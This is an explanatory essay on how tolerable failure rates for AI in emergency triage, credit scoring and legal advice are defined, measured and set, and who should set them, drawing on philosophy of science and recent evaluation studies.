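# Who should set tolerable failure rates for AI in triage, credit and legal advice

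## What a tolerable failure rate is

A tolerable failure rate is the highest frequency of a defined error at which an organisation may use a system. Hospitals, banks and legal services use AI to rank patients by urgency, score loan applicants and answer legal questions. Any such system will sometimes be wrong, so someone has to decide how often is too often. An organisation that never discusses the question still decides it by using a system at whatever error rate that system has.

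Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is the simplest case. Suppose callers to a telephone health line describe their symptoms to an AI system, which gives each caller a score. The line sends everyone who scores above a threshold to hospital. Heart attacks and indigestion can feel alike, so the scores of the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more heart attacks but also sends in more people with indigestion, and raising it does the reverse. The line could eliminate missed heart attacks by sending everyone, or needless trips by sending no one, but no threshold eliminates both.

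### The basic error measures

Suppose 10,000 people call the health line and 200 of them have an emergency. The base rate, which is the share of people assessed who are real cases, is then 2%. The health line can choose between two systems. System A has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of the emergencies, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it does not flag 80% of the callers who have no emergency. System B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The arithmetic is the same whether these are rival products or one model set at two different thresholds.

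A false negative is an emergency that the system misses. A false positive, or false alarm, is a caller it sends to hospital unnecessarily.

| | System A | System B | Send nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, of 200 | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Emergencies missed (false negatives) | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 1,960 | 490 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80.2% | 94.3% | 98.0% |

Accuracy here is the share of all 10,000 callers whom the system sorts correctly. B scores much higher on that measure but misses four times as many emergencies. The last column shows that a health line that sent nobody to hospital would sort 98% of callers correctly, because 9,800 of the 10,000 have no emergency. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general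 population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

The ranking also depends on what share of callers are emergencies. If both systems kept the same sensitivity and specificity at a clinic where 4,000 of every 10,000 patients are emergencies, A would become the more accurate, by 84% to 81%. An accuracy figure without a base rate is therefore very little help in predicting how a system will do elsewhere.

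Sensitivity and specificity are more informative, but they do not show whether A or B is better either. Karaca (2021) explains in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that systems are usually compared by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate. One system is better outright if it has higher sensitivity or a lower false positive rate and is no worse on the other measure. A has higher sensitivity than B (90% against 60%) but also a higher false positive rate (20% against 5%), so neither is better outright.

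Moving the threshold of an existing system only trades false positives for false negatives, so reducing both requires a better system. The philosopher Heather Douglas makes this point about scientific tests in general in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). The same trade-off appeared in *Machine learning models for predicting liver cancer*, a study of hospital patients in China, where lowering the threshold raised sensitivity and reduced specificity. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, a study of emergency admissions at a single site, comes closer to showing a real improvement. Its models raised fewer daily alerts than the existing warning score at all but the highest sensitivities. Even with a better model, the hospital has to choose where to put the threshold.

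### Why the choice between A and B is a value judgement

A health line that switches from B to A catches 60 more emergencies and raises 1,470 more false alarms, or about 25 needless trips for each extra emergency caught. The test results establish this ratio, but whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what happens to people whose emergencies are missed, how 1,470 extra arrivals affect a crowded hospital, and how much weight each harm deserves.

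Philosophers of science have long debated choices of this kind. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because scientists must accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, and no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, an inspector should demand very high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner called this judgement an ethical one because the required confidence differs only because the consequences of a mistake differ.

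Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk. Douglas extended it to the steps before a scientist's final verdict. Toxicologists who dose laboratory animals with dioxin, for instance, must decide how large a difference in cancer rates counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so a harmful chemical is more likely to pass as harmless. Researchers run similar risks when they choose a method or interpret doubtful data, and officials who see only the published conclusion cannot weigh those risks themselves.

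The best-known reply, Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), denied the first premise. If the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, a physician may need to decide whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis serves either the physician or the veterinarian badly. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should state how probable the hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who must act, each of whom knows how serious a mistake would be.

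Rudner had anticipated this and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is. Jeffrey counted this among the weightiest difficulties for the view, and philosophers still disagree about who was right. The health line doesn't need to wait for them to agree, because Jeffrey never claimed that anyone could *act* on a probability alone. On Jeffrey's own account, choosing rationally means multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value to the person choosing. If a caller has a 3% chance of an emergency, the line must still decide whether to send that caller to hospital, and the decision depends on those values as well as the probability. When software makes the choice automatically, someone has already built the values into it as a threshold.

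The vaccine example is also a poor match for triage. It depends on a hypothesis having several uses that no single verdict suits. A triage system has one main use, and its designers know roughly what follows from each error. Jeffrey accepted that in industrial quality control the context usually makes clear which action is being considered, and the health line is much closer to that case than to a general law of nature.

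Jeffrey's advice still holds for what a system should tell a clinician. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives a modern version, using a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. The most likely cause is reflux, at 52%, so a tool that reports only its top answer would output "reflux". Yet the same calculation gives a 30% chance of a heart, lung or aortic emergency. When each possible cause is weighted by how often it kills, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is about 5.6%, compared with 0.1% for someone who really has reflux. A clinician who sees only the label would not see these risks. Humpherys and Jones want the risk judged against a threshold, and the threshold justified by the consequences of acting and of not acting, so the estimate alone does not decide the case.

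Some developers already work as Jeffrey recommended. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* sets no threshold, because doing so involves clinical, operational and ethical considerations, and leaves the balance of errors to health services and regulators. This is reasonable, but it means the hospital must make the value judgement before the system can issue any alerts.

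Values can also enter earlier, during training. Karaca describes how modellers assign a penalty to each kind of error and then adjust the model to minimise the total penalty. Different penalties produce different models from the same data. In credit scoring, the penalties reflect how a bank balances financial risk-taking against security; in cancer detection, modellers penalise a missed cancer far more heavily than a false alarm. Karaca nevertheless keeps part of Jeffrey's distinction, holding that counting how often a finished model is right on a chosen set of test cases involves no social values, but judging whether that is good enough does. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Tom Sterkenburg says that some arguments for calling algorithms value-laden are too quick, but agrees that designers cannot avoid value judgements in practice. This modest claim is enough for tolerable failure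 rates. A statistician can establish that System A misses 20 emergencies in 200, but statistical skill gives nobody special authority to say that 20 is acceptable.

### Four methods of setting the limit

Any threshold leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, argues that such a risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Four methods can justify a residual risk, and each would treat Systems A and B differently.

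The human-baseline method requires the system's error rate to be no higher than the measured rate of the people who do the task now. If nurses on the same health line missed 30 of the 200 emergencies, A would meet the baseline for missed emergencies and B would not. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that someone must still choose whether to compare the system with the average human or the best one.

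Under ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", an organisation starts without a target figure and keeps reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. With System A, it might have to consider whether a nurse could ring back every caller who scored just below the threshold.

Stakeholder deliberation is a structured process in which affected people learn about the errors, discuss them and state what they would accept. For example, patients and ambulance crews would hear that A misses 20 emergencies and raises 1,960 false alarms, hear the corresponding figures for B, and decide which errors they would rather accept.

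A regulator-fixed limit is a number set in advance by a public authority or a professional body acting as one. A minimum sensitivity of 85% would admit A and exclude B, regardless of the nurses' record or the callers' preferences. An authority can also combine methods, for instance by taking its number from a human baseline.

### Who sets the limit today

Usually none of this happens in public. The provider, the organisation that builds the system, chooses a balance of errors during development, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, buys a product with that balance already set. The law does little to change this. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without giving a number, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now being prepared to leave the central choices to providers.

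Providers often don't state the limit, and may never have thought of it as one. Matthew Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, notes that whoever builds the model is left to weight its errors, and that ordinary training weights them all equally. A modeller who keeps that default has in effect decided that a missed heart attack is no worse than a needless trip to hospital. On that weighting, B, with 570 errors, is far better than A, with 1,980, and sending nobody to hospital is better than either. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously asked.

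Outsiders have trouble finding out what limits providers set on failure rates. Silk adds that many companies hide their models' results, or even the fact that the models exist. Medical devices face more scrutiny than most AI products, yet *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that, of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 46.7% had a stated sample size and 4.5% had demographic details of the people tested. These figures describe how tests are reported, so they are only indirect evidence about limits. Still, a hospital will struggle to judge a provider's quoted miss rate if it cannot learn how many patients were tested.

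## Defining a failure in triage, credit and legal advice

A hospital that knows how many patients a provider tested still needs to know what the provider counted as a miss. Every error rate depends on choices about what counts as an error, how severe each error is, which total to divide the errors by, and who decides what the right answer was. Changing any of these choices can change the rate a great deal, even if the system stays the same.

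In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,030 emergency-department cases into the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, where level 1 is the most urgent. The model chose the right level in 57.5% of cases. If a rating one level too urgent also counts as acceptable, the figure rises to 86.1%.

A count of errors doesn't show how large they are. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the patient is, and overtriage means the reverse. Heerschap and colleagues also tested a version of the software that added fixed rules to the model. Among patients who belonged at level 1, the original version undertriaged 67.1% and the version with rules undertriaged 85.1%. The original version's errors were nearly always by a single level. The version with rules put 45.1% of these patients at least two levels too low, which makes it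 much worse than the difference in undertriage rates suggests.

Which patients the rate covers matters just as much. The original version undertriaged 67.1% of level 1 patients but 13.1% of all patients, because it did far better with the rest. A provider could truthfully quote either number, but a hospital worried about its sickest patients needs the level 1 figure.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as the right answer. In triage, it might be the urgency level a nurse recorded at the time, the verdict of a panel of doctors, or the illness the patient turned out to have. These can differ, since a nurse may be right to treat chest pain as urgent even if the cause proves to be indigestion.

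### Triage: the ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the first independent safety test of the product, appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February.

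The team wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, covering 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with test results and vital signs and another with only symptoms and history. The team gave the chatbot each vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance. For each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

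Three physicians had independently set the right answers from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They accepted only one triage level for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The headline results come from the half with one right answer. The chatbot undertriaged emergencies 51.6% of the time and overtriaged patients who could safely stay at home 64.8% of the time. Its remaining responses for both groups were correct.

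The 51.6% is 33 misses in 64 responses about only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. The team later tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. Pooling both sets gives an undertriage rate of 17.2%, while dividing the original 33 misses by all 480 responses in the single-answer half gives 6.9%. Only the share of emergencies missed estimates the danger to someone having one, and two illnesses are too few to estimate it well. As a reviewer noted in the published peer-review file, the 16 experimental conditions barely changed most answers, so the 960 responses were equivalent to far fewer separate tests.

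The four letters also left out a kind of failure that the team had to measure separately and that a limit on undertriage would not have caught. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line message to users at risk of suicide. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included laboratory results and vital signs.

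Other reviewers objected that the test was unrealistic because real patients write less tidily than physicians do, a chatbot that must pick a letter cannot hedge or ask a question, and people in an obvious emergency are more likely to call an ambulance. OpenAI also says the tool can advise "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician" but is not for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some users will bring emergencies to it regardless, and that tidy vignettes make the task easier, so error rates in real use are probably higher. A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, which Ranji compares with the study in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, gives this some support. In that trial, a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when members of the public supplied the information.

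A retest on other models suggests that test format can raise or lower the measured failure rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the same four emergency vignettes, the models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original wording and lettered answers. The rate was 50% when the team rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely. It was 21% with the rewritten vignettes and a one-letter answer.

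The scorers had classed every free-text miss as advice to "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For the ketoacidosis case without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Many clinicians would call that sensible advice, and a physician who audited a sample judged it safe. The models answered afresh in each format, so the format may also have changed what they recommended, and the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from scoring alone.

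The same physician disputed the study's answer for the asthma case, doubting that a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses had to go to hospital at once. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the original 33 misses. One dissenting physician is weak evidence against three who worked from guidelines. The doubt is more reasonable for the version without test results, which produced 15 of the 28 misses, than for the version in which blood and breathing measurements pointed towards respiratory failure. The study is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled a particular kind of worsening illness in January 2026, but poor evidence that it missed half of all emergencies.

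### Credit: outcomes that the lender never sees

A credit-scoring system tries to catch defaults. A false negative is a borrower who gets a loan and fails to repay it, and a false positive is an applicant whom the lender refuses but who would have repaid. The lender discovers false negatives when the payments stop, but it doesn't discover false positives because those applicants never receive the loan.

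Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a lender computes a score from the application, compares the score with a threshold, and observes repayment only if the score passes. The lender's decision therefore determines which of its errors it can count.

Outcomes can be missing for most cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender. Excluding loans with no final outcome yet, the records contain 337,277 refusals and 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. The default rate of 16.2% therefore covers only the 14% of applicants who were accepted. If 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, LendingClub's decisions had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 14%, and about 270,000 people were wrongly refused. If 60% would have defaulted, sensitivity was 96%, specificity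 was 25%, and about 135,000 people were wrongly refused. The repayment records fit both assumptions equally well.

Testing a new model on past borrowers doesn't solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies. Running the model on refused applicants doesn't help either. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on lending to small Malaysian businesses, reports that a model built from approved applicants rated 256 of 264 refused applicants as high risk and none as low risk, and presents this as a sign that the refusals were well founded. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The ratings match the earlier decisions, as one would expect from a model trained only on applicants whom those decisions had approved.

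Lenders have a partial remedy in reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of accepted ones. Crook and Banasik tested the assumption linking the two groups in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, as *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) recounts. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants and saw 169 defaults. It concludes that the data cannot identify what reject inference tries to correct, although its author had co-written an earlier analysis that applied such a correction to the same records. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, however, finds modest gains from reject inference and larger ones from correcting how lenders evaluate their models.

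A lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and record how many default. If LendingClub had lent to a random 1% of its refusals, it would have made about 3,370 extra loans. With a true default rate of 40%, that sample would have estimated the rate to within about 1.7 percentage points, which is enough to calculate a usable sensitivity and specificity. But about 1,350 of the loans would have defaulted, losing the lender money and leaving some borrowers with debts they could not pay, so the method raises a moral problem as well as a financial one. Still, it uses real outcomes instead of the assumptions behind reject inference, and without something like it a regulator will have trouble enforcing any limit on wrongful refusals.

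### Legal advice: four kinds of failure

A legal chatbot may invent a legal authority, such as a court case. It may misstate the law, for instance by citing a real case for something the court never decided. It may overlook a deadline or a claim the client could have made. Or its advice may be correct but useless to the person who asked. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) divides legal errors more finely, with separate classes for the wrong court, the wrong deadline and an overlooked exception.

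Invented citations are the easiest errors in legal advice to count. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT service and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 GPT-4o model, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

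Those are rates per citation, but a judge receives whole documents. If a document contains ten citations and each has an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 49%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower the figure. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, so the risk per document can rise even when the rate per citation is steady. Other researchers count errors by query. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a test by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. That range is not comparable with the 6.57% because the denominator and the definition of an error both differ.

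*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the coverage of the checker's database also determines the reported rate of invented cases, since a real case missing from the database looks like an invented one.

A check for invented cases does not show whether a real case supports the argument it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should measure this support under the law of the relevant place and date. Demir reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI-generated material, and that in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

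Demir also tested whether models answer "none of these" when no correct court ruling is available. Each of 5,314 questions offered several rulings and that option, and Demir had removed the correct ruling from 1,670 of them. Six generative models picked a ruling anyway in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 cases. Four models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text did so in 30% to 61%. A model called Jev had the lowest rate, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the cases where the correct ruling was there. A limit on wrong citations alone would favour Jev without counting the correct rulings it misses.

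In October 2025 Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested whole answers to 200 American legal research questions from three specialist products and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians, who did not know which product had written each answer, scored accuracy at 78% to 81%. They scored the quality of the cited sources and the usability of the answer separately. The results may make the field look better than it is, because Vals AI tested only products whose makers had agreed and let them withdraw before publication.

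A year later Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), also at Vals AI, tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 on 413 new questions in *Legal Research Bench*. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available marks, but only 42.9% of its answers were fully correct, meaning that they included every necessary element and a valid source for each citation. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers lacked at least one element that the attorneys had given the highest weight. A lawyer who will check and complete the answer might reasonably care about the 85.4%, but someone who will act on it as it stands, without a lawyer, should care about the 42.9%.

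Even a correct answer to the question asked can fail the client. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 chatbots with conversations built from 65 American court cases about people who had practised law without a licence. Software classified 58.4% of the 26,910 responses as legal advice of a kind that courts reserve for lawyers. A regulator who applied that rule strictly would count all of those responses as failures, however good the advice, and set the tolerable rate at zero.

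Escher and colleagues also asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each. The sample is too small to estimate a failure rate, but the attorneys found problems that no citation check would detect. Chatbots did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries, so a client might never claim for them. Several told homeowners how to stop a forced sale, for example by filing for bankruptcy, without asking about their finances or whether a delay would help them. This advice would have stopped the sale but might have left the owner worse off.

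The failures that most need a limit may therefore not be the easiest to measure. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch a case the AI invented, but if the AI leaves out a deadline, the client has nothing to look up. In deportation proceedings, missing a deadline may cause a permanent loss.

### Weighing one error against another

A limit on missed emergencies alone would push a health line towards sending everyone to hospital, so whoever sets the limit has to say how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be the probability that a caller has an emergency, C_FN the cost of missing it, and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the caller at home has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and sending the caller to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending is better when the first is larger than the second, which works out as:

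p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the caller with a 3% chance of an emergency should go to hospital. If a miss is only ten times worse, the threshold is about 9% and the same caller should stay at home.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between Systems A and B. A produces 60 fewer misses than B but 1,470 more false alarms, so the two are equally good if one miss is as bad as 1,470 / 60 = 24.5 false alarms, and A is better if a miss is worse than that. The table gives the total harm from each option, measured in false alarms.

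| One miss counts as | Send nobody | System B | System A | Send everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 200 | 570 | 1,980 | 9,800 |
| 10 false alarms | 2,000 | 1,290 | 2,160 | 9,800 |
| 100 false alarms | 20,000 | 8,490 | 3,960 | 9,800 |
| 500 false alarms | 100,000 | 40,490 | 11,960 | 9,800 |

A is the best of the four options for any weight between 24.5 and 392. People who disagree about whether a missed emergency is 50 or 300 times worse than a needless trip can still agree on A, so a rough weight is often enough. But the break-even point applies only to this group of callers. At the clinic where 4,000 of every 10,000 patients are emergencies, A avoids 1,200 misses and adds 900 false alarms, so it is better whenever a miss counts as more than 0.75 of a false alarm.

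Whoever applies the formula has to decide whose costs to include. Suppose a default costs a lender $5,000 and a repaid loan earns it $500. The lender does best to refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 500/5,500, or 9.1%. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $500, and the lender has to count that, the threshold rises to 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. Applicants between the two thresholds get a loan only if the lender has to count their loss.

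Demir knows of no study that compares the harm of a wrong legal citation with that of a needless check by a lawyer, and so tries several ratios of one harm to the other. When the two errors count equally, one cheap model does nearly as well as any combination of models. When a wrong citation counts ten times as much, the best arrangement usually sends more than half of the questions to a person. Demir concludes that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the ratio, because a first motion by someone without a lawyer and an appeal by a large firm have different stakes.

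A single ratio also treats all misses alike, although a patient rated one level too low is usually in less danger than one rated three levels too low. Whoever sets the limit can give each kind of miss its own weight, but then has more weights to defend.

Finally, the rule needs a probability that matches how often emergencies occur, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time.

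## Using human performance as the limit

The human-baseline method sets the limit on an AI's failure rate by comparing the AI with people who do the same work. A health line can use it to check whether an AI would miss more emergencies than its nurses do, even if it cannot say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed emergency. The health line chooses which humans to compare the AI with and tests both on the same cases. It also decides whether the AI has to beat the humans or only match them, and sets a margin, the largest shortfall it would treat as unimportant.

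### Choosing the human

Whether an AI meets a limit based on human performance can depend on which human sets it. Suppose a health line's nurses catch 66% of emergencies on average, its best nurse catches 85%, and an AI catches 70%. The AI passes if the limit is the average nurse's rate but fails if it is the best nurse's. For people who call at night, when no nurse is on duty, the alternative to the AI is no advice.

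*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) compares the AI with the "best, reasonably available" human who would otherwise have made the decision. The best nurse can't take every call, and a poor nurse is a weak standard even if nobody better is on shift. In practice, the comparison is usually with whoever the AI replaces. This is a sensible default because it shows how the change will affect patients, but it gives no baseline for the night callers.

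### How often nurses are wrong

The largest study of how accurately nurses use the Emergency Severity Index is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It examined 5,315,176 adult visits from 2016 to 2020 at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 emergency departments. Five emergency physicians and three nurses first agreed on which treatments, and how many kinds of test or scan, fitted each of the five urgency levels. Software then compared the level the triage nurse had assigned with the care the patient received. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the software's result agreed with it 96% of the time.

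By this measure, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%. Their sensitivity for critical illness, the share of critically ill patients they put in the two most urgent levels, was 65.9%, and their specificity was 83.4%. The same records therefore give very different error rates depending on how error is defined.

| Error | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undertriage that the team classed as meaningful | All visits | 1.1% |
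| Any undertriage | All visits | 3.3% |
| Critically ill patient placed in levels 3 to 5 | Critically ill patients | 34.1% |
| Patient placed below level 1 | The most critically ill patients | 60.9% |

The last row covers about 28,400 patients (0.5% of visits) who, for example, needed a ventilator or intensive care within an hour of arriving. If an AI placed all of them too low but otherwise did as well as the nurses, undertriage across all visits would rise only from 3.3% to 3.5%, a change that a hospital using 3.3% as its baseline might hardly notice.

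Undertriage also varied threefold between the 21 hospitals, and error rates differed by race. An AI that matched the average hospital could improve triage at the worst hospital but worsen it at the best, so each hospital should measure its own nurses' error rates if it can.

The study judged nurses with hindsight. A patient may get worse after triage, and no nurse could have caught every such case, so 65.9% is a poor guide to how careful the nurses were. Hindsight doesn't make a comparison with AI unfair if the AI faces the same cases and scoring. The figures also predate version 5 of the index, which came out in 2023.

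### How AI compares with nurses

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. This is the right test of which is more capable. A hospital setting a limit, however, needs to test each under the conditions in which it would work, because a nurse will see the patient and the AI may get only a typed summary.

Nover and colleagues came close to this in a 2025 study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that more than 500 nurses assessed nearly 50,000 visits over two months. The nurses and a machine-learning model each predicted at triage whether a patient would be admitted. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the nurses correctly predicted 64.8% of admissions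 and the model 70.8%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Both were checked against recorded admissions, not against each other's judgment. But admission is an imperfect measure of urgency, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day.

The answer key was a bigger problem in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital and treated the physicians' own triage decisions as the right answers. The best model agreed with the physicians in 61.7% of cases. A model that corrected a physician's mistake was marked wrong, so no model could have outscored the physicians. The study also excluded unusable responses, which made up 2.1% to 9.6% of cases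 depending on the model. A hospital should count those as failures, because a patient without a usable answer still needs triage.

In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) compared the ratings of nurses and two chatbots with those of paediatric specialists. The specialists assessed 1,505 children at an emergency department in Istanbul without seeing the nurses' ratings.

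| | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 53.1% | 76.1% | 47.0% |
| Critical patients caught, of 129 | 48 (37.2%) | 107 (82.9%) | 126 (97.7%) |
| Undertriaged | 34.5% | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| Overtriaged | 12.4% | 9.1% | 36.3% |
| Wrong by two or more levels | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.0% |

ChatGPT 4o did better than the nurses in every row of the table. Grok 3 caught nearly all the critical patients, but it overtriaged about three times as many children as the nurses did and made more large errors.

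The team did not check how often two specialists would have agreed about the same child, and it excluded children who came by ambulance or with injuries. Despite these weaknesses, ChatGPT 4o's lead is too large to dismiss easily, and newer models may do better, since the version tested dates from May 2024. The baseline also depended on the patient, since nurses caught 59.5% of critical cases among children with a chronic illness but only 28.3% among the rest.

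These nurses undertriaged 34.5% of patients and Kaiser's undertriaged 3.3%, although both groups used the same index. Much of the gap probably arises because one study judged nurses' decisions against a specialist's opinion and the other against the treatment given. ChatGPT 4o's 14.8% is less than half of the first figure and more than four times the second, so a provider could make the same system look safe or dangerous by choosing which baseline to quote. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) found a similar spread among AI tools, with undertriage from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition of undertriage.

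Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. In the four that allowed a direct comparison, AI-assisted triage had a higher AUC than conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120. AUC is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. Because AUC summarises performance over all thresholds and a hospital uses only one, the reviewers warn that a higher AUC does not establish that AI is better at that threshold. They project that, per 10,000 visits, AI could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is about one to ten extra false alarms for each extra case caught, far fewer than the 25 in the health-line example. But the projection rests on assumed base rates and thresholds, so hospitals should not treat it as a measured result.

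### How AI compares with lawyers and lenders

Vals AI has produced the clearest lawyer baselines. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Vals AI's first study compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks, and that the tools often did as well or better. In the October 2025 test of legal research, lawyers from one American firm answered the same 200 questions as the AI products. They had two weeks and could use any research tool without generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the products 74% to 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and Alexi's product 80%, according to a press release from Alexi.

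The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types and gave fewer answers that scored zero. Vals AI thinks they lost marks because their shorter answers left out elements that the marking scheme required. On this evidence, someone who wants the best average answer should prefer the AI products, but someone who most fears a worthless answer has some reason to prefer the lawyers. The lawyers' 69% is not comparable with the 85.4% that Claude Opus 4.8 earned in 2026, because the questions and the marking were different.

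The strongest experiment is in credit. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large American car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an automated system. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative difference of 6.8%. Humans and the automated system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

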